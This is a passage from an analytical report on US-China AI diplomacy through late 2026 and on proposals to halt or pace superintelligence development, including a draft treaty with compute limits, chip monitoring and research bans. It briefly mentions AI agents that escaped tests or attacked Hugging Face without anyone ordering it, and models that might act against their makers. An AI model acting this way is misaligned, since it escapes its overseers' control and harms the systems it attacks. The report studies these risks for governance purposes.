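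If they are right, the stakes in the worked example should be smaller. If winning is worth +2 and losing −2, with no intermediate gains, stopping is the better choice whatever the rival does, even when a is only 5% and b is 10%. Much depends on whether self-improving AI would break the pattern by turning a short lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson doubt it would, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Aschenbrenner and others who fear losing the race expect that it would.

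### Is China racing to superintelligence?

All of this assumes that both governments want superintelligence. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, September 2025) described the idea of a race as "powerful, yet misleading", because Beijing's strategy puts long-term development first. Six months later, Chan found that Chinese companies were competing to make AI cheaper to run, get more people using it and build it into machines. A study summarised by D3, a Harvard research institute, similarly describes China's priority as using AI in many parts of the physical economy.

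Official policy fits this description. Beijing's "AI Plus" initiative aims to put AI into industry, services, health care and government, according to DW. In *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer expected 2026 to be the year China tried to turn its technical progress into economic and social change. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they advised the United States not to provoke it into starting.

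The heads of several Chinese companies, however, are reportedly pursuing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. An article reproduced on the website Personal Learnings quotes Zhipu's chief executive saying that he founded the company to explore what artificial general intelligence is, and reports that the founders of Moonshot and MiniMax have the same goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has presented a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. China's leaders haven't shunned these executives. The premier, Li Qiang, invited MiniMax's founder to a meeting early in 2026.

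So the best evidence is that some Chinese companies are aiming for superintelligence, while their government mainly wants AI to be widely used. The government's reasons are less clear. It may not want superintelligence, may not believe it is near, or may lack the chips to pursue it. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that, on current assessments, China is "not close" to getting AI to automate AI research. If Beijing is holding back because it can't compete, it may change its mind when it can. Even if China only wants good AI for its factories and hospitals, it will still produce strong models, as Chinese companies already do.

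The evidence weakens the argument that the United States must race because China is racing. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race could bring one about by worsening the security dilemma. The evidence also makes a narrow agreement look easier for Beijing to accept, because it would be giving up something it doesn't seem to be pursuing very hard. A broad halt to frontier training would be much harder for it to accept, because the models it wants to spread through the economy come from the same companies and chips.

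## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI, to alert each other to AI incidents and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. None of these commitments is legally binding, and the newest is known mainly from an American official's television interview. The two countries have not agreed to a narrow limit on projects aimed at superintelligence or to a broad halt to frontier training.

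### Geneva and Lima, 2024

US and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each side then released its own official summary. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Geneva as a "setting up the table" meeting that produced no substantive agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the talks stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical specialists.

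Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The statement didn't cover conventional weapons or provide any way to check compliance. It also left room for AI elsewhere in a nuclear system, such as in early-warning software. If that software wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still formally have made the decision.

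CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. It wants the United States and China to look for red lines both can accept, and scholars and retired officers to continue the discussion unofficially.

Official talks on AI then lapsed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls the gap "remarkable" given how fast the technology was advancing.

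### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no details of how the talks would work.

Bessent, who leads US relations with China, had been more specific during the summit. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes him as wanting a "protocol" on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". This would be difficult while Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, a practice that Beijing promotes abroad.

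Chinese specialists had modest hopes. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. A Tsinghua expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She suggested narrower work, such as technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises, a shared vocabulary and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She was particularly worried that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

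MacCarthy and Schonander also favoured a narrow dialogue. They advised the governments to exchange technical practices without negotiating over them, and to leave out export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. Such talks would be easier to sustain, but they would exclude most of what either government could offer the other in return for a limit on development.

### Washington, September 2026

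Each side went into the next round suspicious of the other. Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions. Its two main points, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), were that the governments should separate genuine security threats from technological competition and that the United States should first prove that any rules would bind its own companies.

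The American proposals were limited. Washington suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. It also proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

The two governments' trade teams discussed AI when they met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks with the stock phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive". According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry counts them as the first session of the new AI dialogue. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue under the arrangements they already use for trade negotiations.

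That gives the dialogue senior leaders who meet regularly. But the same two men handle tariffs, so it will be hard to follow MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to keep trade disputes out of the AI talks. Neither is a computer scientist, so they would need to bring technical experts to avoid repeating the Geneva mismatch.

Trump and Xi endorsed the results at their summit, and each government then published its own list of outcomes. The American list is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts the White House's passage on AI next to the one from China's State Council, and they are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue and a channel for incidents, but the White House uses the terms "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the State Council uses "China-U.S.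 AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House says the next exchange will be held "by November 2026", and the State Council says "in November 2026".

The two governments use different names partly because of Trump's vanity and partly because they differ on what Beijing had accepted. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the State Council kept writing "AI". The American term covers all AI, so the difference shouldn't change what the delegations may discuss.

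A more serious gap is that "incident" is undefined, so an American official could reasonably report every agent that escapes a test, or only an attack that shuts down a power grid.

According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the Chinese list also included a promise that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it could help in a crisis caused by AI.

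Before the summit, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed five results that would move the governments towards slowing AI development. The governments achieved the first, an emergency channel, and part of another, a working group with a date for its next meeting, though the think tank had wanted that group to discuss the speed of development. They didn't define a "genuine security threat", declare that research on controlling AI should be public, or issue a joint presidential statement about loss of control.

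### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations again on 10 November, when he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

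Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese readout said both sides would cooperate more on AI and drug control. They also promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had used since May. The United States had not yet published its own account.

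The most specific result emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Bessent's interview is therefore the main evidence that the understanding exists.

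His wording also leaves the scope of his promise uncertain. In one sentence he said that humans must be involved in "any" military decision and that AI must not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later he mentioned only major operations. A promise covering any decision might forbid a missile-defence system from firing at an incoming missile without human approval, while one covering only major operations could let a drone choose its own targets in a small skirmish. "Involved" is also vague, because it includes an officer who spends only five seconds approving a machine's recommendation.

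Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He supports the understanding because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for humans. But he thinks nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war. Negotiators would need them to decide where to set those limits.

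It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. The Korea Times took the White House's "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent's speech seems to fit that reading. If so, the governments kept their promise when the presidents discussed AI on 19 November. But The Straits Times and AsiaOne, in their reports on the summit, describe no separate session between delegations and no exchange of testing methods. As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month.

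### Would either government slow down?

On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause at a public event: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, his words describe a trust dilemma, in which the United States would pause if it were confident that China would too. The Center for American Progress presents that as the optimistic reading, the pessimistic one being that Washington would keep going whatever China did.

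Trump's remarks mostly support the pessimistic reading. Before the September summit he said of the technology, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and claimed that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After the talks he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. In the same answer he said both that they had discussed the subject at length and that they hadn't spent much time on it.

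By 19 November Trump's tone had softened. Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the Shenzhen summit he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two remarks are compatible if he means rules that only Washington and Beijing would write, but neither government has published any. Bessent still said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using Chinese models.

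Chinese officials talk more about risk than Trump does, but they haven't publicly offered to slow AI development. Xi said in Washington that AI development should be "always under human control", as he had said in similar terms at the launch of China's proposed world AI body. He also offered to work with the United States against "misuse or malicious use". A government could favour all of this while its companies trained larger models every year. When Amodei called in September for the industry to pace itself, Chinese leaders and state-backed media called his warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage.

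Trump had called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Each government therefore treated a proposed slowdown as a benefit to the other. They can't both be right, and a slowdown that both countries observed might give neither an advantage. But if each government expects a trap, talk of a pause will make it more suspicious until somebody proposes terms it can check.

Washington and Beijing also disagree about where their talks should lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the Chinese list appeared, Guo called the same dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls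 US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This disagreement needn't stop the two governments from running a hotline together, but it could matter as soon as they want other countries to accept rules they have agreed.

### What a Democratic Congress could change

Republicans lost control of Congress in the November midterm elections, and the new members take their seats in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, expects the Democrats to press the administration to enforce or restore strict controls on advanced AI chips. He thinks Beijing wants to strengthen Xi's personal ties with Trump before then because it senses that "there might be a storm coming". The US-China trade truce also expires on 10 January unless the two countries extend it.

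Other Democrats want to limit American companies. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's November essay by calling on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, without waiting until 2027. Khanna has proposed inspections agreed with China, which is closer to a bilateral deal. Democrats are therefore divided between staying ahead of China, stopping first and negotiating.

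Congress has limited power over diplomacy. The president conducts negotiations, a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has more influence over small practical steps. It could fund CAISI to compare tests with Chinese specialists, or forbid the spending. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from using federal money to cooperate directly with China without special permission, and it could restrict cooperation on AI testing in the same way.

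A domestic law might also help meet Beijing's demand that any rules bind American companies first. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already partly met it. The Trump administration has restricted the release of some American models, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. A federal law with similar duties would be easier for Chinese negotiators to cite than a mix of state laws and unpublished federal arrangements.

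### What the measures could do

The commitments made so far could reduce some dangers, if the two governments fill in the missing details.

| Measure | How firm it is | What it might prevent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both governments published it | A launch decided by a machine | Any check, or limits on AI that advises the humans |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Both published it, and one session took place | Misjudging the other side's plans | An agreed agenda |
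| Incident channel, 2026 | Both published it | Mistaking a rogue agent for an attack | A definition of "incident" |
| Military crisis memorandum, 2026 | Promised, according to Xinhua | Escalation after a clash | A signed text |
| Sharing of test methods, 2026 | Bessent expected it | Accidents with poorly tested models | A list of tests to share |
| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | Bessent's account only | An attack started by a machine | A written text and an agreed scope |

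The incident channel would let one government tell the other that an attack by AI agents was not deliberate. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have seen a large, coordinated attack from American computers. A message from Washington saying that nobody had ordered it might have prevented retaliation. But OpenAI needed a week to identify the agents as its own, and until then Washington would have had nothing to pass on. The channel will work only if companies detect such incidents quickly and tell their governments at once, which is a matter for national law.

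The Chinese government would also have to believe the message, since a state that had launched a cyberattack itself could use the channel to blame a rogue agent. To convince Beijing, Washington might need to hand over records of what the agents did, and those could reveal how an American company builds and tests its models. Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a mixed record. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Pentagon officials said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

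Exchanging test methods could make accidents less likely if it helped developers in both countries find dangerous behaviour before release. But neither this nor any of the other measures would oblige anyone to delay a release or stop training after a bad result. None of them limits computing power, bans a capability or lets inspectors into a data centre, so a company in either country could build superintelligence without breaking any promise in the table.

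Analysts disagree about whether the talks could later lead to limits. Some of those quoted by CBS News thought the Washington summit mattered because it set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Xiao argues that the two sides can cooperate on practical matters while competing, even if they distrust each other. AFP's reporters, in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, described the same summit as marked "more by pomp than substance". Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but doubted that summits would change relations much and warned against "excessive illusions".

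The record supports Zhu so far. The two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and not again until September 2026, and most of what they have promised since still lacks the details officials would need to act on it. Optimists can reply that the September channel gives the governments a practical reason to agree on which AI incidents are serious. That discussion could lead them to ask which capabilities cause such incidents, and then whether companies should be allowed to develop them. CCTV's post even mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, but the two governments have not yet included that idea in anything they have agreed.

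## What would an agreement to prevent superintelligence have to contain?

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most complete attempt to write an agreement that would stop companies from building superintelligence. It would ban the largest training runs, put nearly all AI chips under inspection and restrict research.

### The limits on training

Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to report its plans in advance, show its code and data to inspectors, and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because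 companies could otherwise keep improving them.

The table gives the time that groups of H100 chips would need to reach each limit, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Limit | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations: monitoring starts | 7 days | 3 hours | under 2 minutes |
| 10²³: ban on further training of old models | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
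| 10²⁴: ban on training new models | 2 years | 12 days | under 3 hours |

The times in the table are based on fast, low-precision arithmetic. At a more cautious speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would be about 2.5 times as long.

The upper limit is lower than what leading developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Companies rarely publish such figures for their best models, so the comparison with 2026 models is rougher. A company that trained a model on 100,000 H100s for three months would use nearly 800 times the limit.

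Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low because setting it too high could be disastrous and because better methods will get more capability from each operation. The limit would also cover models that have done no great harm, so the treaty's technical staff could allow larger runs for uses they judged safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for limits below what states already have. It made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

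### Chips in monitored sites

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any individuals, and a group that small would take years to do the amount of training that would be banned. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of smaller groups above the limit would keep their chips but move them into bigger sites and use them remotely. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards and could limit how many were made each year.

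Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement must track existing chips as well as new ones. Tracking only new chips would be simpler, and they will soon outnumber the old ones, but Scher and colleagues think the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, even if those are a small share of the total. They also distrust voluntary registration, since each government would assume the other was hiding some chips.

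The timetable needs work, because a government that followed the proposal's own implementation plan would breach the treaty. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every group of chips above the limit. Under the plan, they would reach clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years to reach the smallest.

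A stricter agreement could destroy the chips and close the factories. A country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas one with a large data centre could start a forbidden training run the same day. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning because they want people to keep using existing AI services such as ChatGPT and are optimistic that governments would detect a violation and act.

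### Who would be in charge?

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Other powerful states could join the Council later. A technical body would do the daily work, such as keeping the list of approved training methods, but either country could veto its actions.

These vetoes would stop either government from weakening the agreement alone, but they would also make it hard to tighten. If someone discovered a much more efficient way to train models, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it, and the one whose companies gained most from the old limits might refuse. The Council would also need consensus to order an inspection of a suspected site, so Washington or Beijing could block inspections of its own sites. Each could still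 use its own intelligence agencies to monitor the other.

### The case for limiting research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but their draft agreement would cover research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it didn't make general-purpose AI more capable.

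Scher and colleagues argue mainly from an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. Eventually home computers would be enough. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they don't think governments should.

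Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another jump of that size, or an entirely different approach to AI that needed few chips, could undermine the agreement with little warning.

The argument for a research ban is strong if the halt is meant to last decades, but weaker if it is short. The estimate that computing needs fall by two-thirds each year describes a period when companies were building ever larger clusters, and developers find better methods partly by running experiments on those clusters. A limit on training would therefore slow research even if research stayed legal. If computing needs fell by only a third each year, a hundredfold reduction would take about eleven years, so an agreement meant to last five or ten years might manage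 without a research ban. But nobody knows how much the limit would slow research, and it would do little about an approach that needed few chips from the start.

### Could governments enforce it?

Scher and colleagues think a research ban is feasible because few people can do the research. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they worked, and put auditors in the riskiest organisations. Paying researchers to do other work could also help. A centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their skills to other states.

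Scher and colleagues concede that a small group pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Their plan also assumes that AI research needs people, which is becoming less true. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for a similar length of time. The models achieved a 97% improvement and the humans 23%. If a company can do forbidden research with a few trusted employees and many AI systems, interviewing its former staff will reveal less.

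American law offers a shaky precedent for a ban on publishing better ways to train AI. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979, the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works, but it later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. A ban on publishing AI training methods would probably be harder to defend in court, because AI is a commercial product.

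A research ban could also hinder alignment research, which the halt is supposed to make time for. Alignment researchers often need to change how AI is trained, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. The technical body would have to decide whether each project was mainly about control or capability. Being too strict would hold back alignment research, but if the body were too lenient, companies would describe their ordinary research as safety work.

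### When would it end?

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until alignment is solved, which could take decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require several years of success in solving alignment problems, broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. They might also want a single, globally monitored project to take over development.

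These conditions leave a lot to judgment. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, which the agreement would ban. Success with smaller models would therefore be weak evidence about superintelligence. Scientists could disagree indefinitely, and since the Council works by consensus, one government could keep the halt in place after the other wanted to end it.

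A dissatisfied government could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its monitored AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for such a demand. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to disarm first, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. That would make withdrawal less tempting, but either side could also use the switches in an unrelated crisis.

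### What it would cost

Most obviously, an agreement would deprive people of whatever benefits better models might have brought. Scher and colleagues answer that existing models would stay in use and that work on specialised AI could continue. This would preserve many benefits, but not the discoveries that only a more capable general model could make. Companies and their investors would also lose money, much of it spent on data centres for training larger models.

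The United States would give up its lead in developing AI. Other benefits may not make up for that loss for people who want the lead as protection against China. Scher and colleagues reply that racing is more dangerous. The loss would also be smaller than it sounds, because American companies would keep more chips than their Chinese rivals and could run more copies of the permitted models.

Inspections could leak secrets, and the draft's rules for preventing this seem to conflict. Inspectors would see a developer's code and data under supervision and couldn't take any of it away, but the technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. An American company that trained a medium-sized model would therefore risk giving its methods to Beijing, and a Chinese company would run the same risk with Washington. Negotiators would have to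 choose between protecting commercial secrets and letting each government check the evidence for itself.

A government could also abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence with almost no public oversight. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, making their use public and having several countries share control. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it is fifty years away, people would live under the new powers for decades before superintelligence became a threat.

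### A halt has to come before the danger

Scher and colleagues think it would be too late if governments waited until AI was clearly dangerous before halting its development. Once a company has trained a model, anyone with a copy can run it. If running it is enough to cause a catastrophe, an agreement has to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. It also has to control the use of any model that can do much of AI research itself, because such a model could discover more efficient methods that make limits on computing power less effective. They wrote their draft for a world without either kind of model, and in August 2025 they didn't think existing models were clearly that capable.

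For cyberattacks, that world may be over. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for cyber capability, the highest level on its own scale, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

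A halt on training would leave Astra running. Since OpenAI hasn't published Astra's weights, an agreement could still control it in the data centres where it runs, and inspectors would already be there. Besides confirming that nobody was training a new model, they would have to check that OpenAI kept its safeguards switched on and perhaps examine what people were asking Astra to do. That would be more intrusive, and Scher and colleagues don't know how well it would work.

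Open-weight models would make such controls much weaker. In the UK testing described earlier, the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks in July. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match Astra at hacking between January and April 2027. Sixteen H100s might be enough to run it, and the monitoring wouldn't cover a cluster that small. An agreement to keep Astra's abilities from becoming widely available would therefore have to cover open-weight releases within months.

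Superintelligence is a different matter, because a model can be very good at hacking without being able to replace AI researchers. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it added that people still set its research priorities. IFP found mixed evidence on whether automation was making AI improve faster. Anthropic's tests suggested that it was, but tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August.

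So a halt might still come in time to prevent loss of control, but too late to prevent some kinds of misuse. Scher and colleagues repeated in their July 2026 conference paper that the agreement would be sufficient "if implemented today". An updated draft would at least need rules for the use of the strongest existing models.

The need for speed is hard to reconcile with the one possible path to an agreement that they suggest. It begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The governments would then set up secure channels, tell each other about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. Past arms control has often developed like this, and the incident channel announced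 in September 2026 fits the early part. But Washington and Beijing haven't made even the opening declaration, and companies may train the systems that the agreement has to prevent while the governments are still building confidence.

### Pausing only when models cross a line

A conditional agreement would let development continue until models came close to posing a global threat. A 2025 South China Morning Post article proposed that Trump and Xi sign such a treaty. A worldwide network of AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would judge whether models were safe, and governments would use their control over computing power to make developers cooperate. A government that thought dangerous AI was decades away could sign because it would expect the treaty to impose almost no burden until then.

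An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four similar schemes for companies, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test models and pause if they have dangerous capabilities. In each, developers would resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

The weakness of relying on tests is that they measure a model that already exists. A developer may not learn that a model has crossed the line until afterwards, when somebody could steal it or it could act against its makers. Negotiators could reduce this danger by setting the line well below the level they feared, or by testing models repeatedly during training. But the more cautious they were, the sooner the pause would begin, and the less attractive it would be to governments that had signed because they expected to give up little.

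An agreement would also need to specify what happens once a model crosses a red line. When Astra reached OpenAI's own threshold for cyber capability, the company released the model with restricted access. That may have been a reasonable way to deal with misuse, but a treaty that let each developer choose its own response might never produce a pause.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many people inside the AI companies want governments to prepare for a slowdown without starting one yet. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international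 coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow down alone.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories asked for ways to coordinate in future, not for a slower pace now. This probably explains why so many senior people signed. It also means that granting the request wouldn't by itself prevent superintelligence. Governments would have better tools for checking an agreement, but they would still have to decide whether to make one.

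Sam Altman said in a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing AI development. They wrote that such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

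Amodei set out his own plan later that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

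Evaluators inside a company could notice a sudden acceleration in research that counting chips would miss. Their reports might eventually reassure a rival government, if it trusted them. But to slow the race, the companies would also have to agree on a pace, and Chinese developers would have to keep to it as well.

### Slowing only the riskiest research

IFP tries to make "pacing" more precise. It proposes that the US government identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as making models safer or developing new uses for existing ones. Progress could still be much faster than it is now.

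A speed limit on AI progress would mainly protect against a sudden leap. Suppose automated research could compress ten years of progress at today's speed into one. If governments held companies to twice today's speed, the same progress would take five years. Safety researchers would gain four years, and people would have longer to protect hospitals and power grids from new kinds of attack. But the same systems would still exist at the end. A speed limit prevents a superintelligence catastrophe only if the extra years are enough to solve alignment, or if governments are willing to stop development when they aren't.

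Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. It wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. It also recommends building a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify, and using the new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI. These measures would make a later agreement easier to check. But IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time and leverage. Beijing already calls such controls economic coercion, so tighter ones could make China less willing to work on the guidelines.

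### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that the two countries should build advanced AI together. They think a halt is unrealistic because a government that gives up advanced AI loses the medical discoveries and wealth it might have produced, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools. Copying a model also costs almost nothing, so if the leading country shared its best model, the other would catch up at once and neither could dominate.

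But neither government would trust the other to share its best model, so Goldstein and Salib propose merging two leading companies, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory with enough money, talent and chips to stay ahead of everyone else. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because the same model is far more useful to a country that can run 10,000 times as many copies.

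The proposal addresses the danger of war better than the danger of losing control of AI. As Goldstein and Salib argue, the laboratory could be more careful because it would have no rivals. But it would still be trying to build the most capable AI in the world, and merging two companies wouldn't solve the problem of aligning it. Scher and colleagues would allow a project like this only after researchers had solved that problem.

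It would also be hard to check. Each government would need to know that the other was not hiding a better model in another company or a military programme. It would also need an inventory much like the one in the draft treaty to confirm how chips were divided. The US would have to give up most of its advantage in computing power, a larger concession than the draft requires. And the arrangement would fail if another company, such as Google, overtook the joint laboratory.

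The proposals compare as follows.

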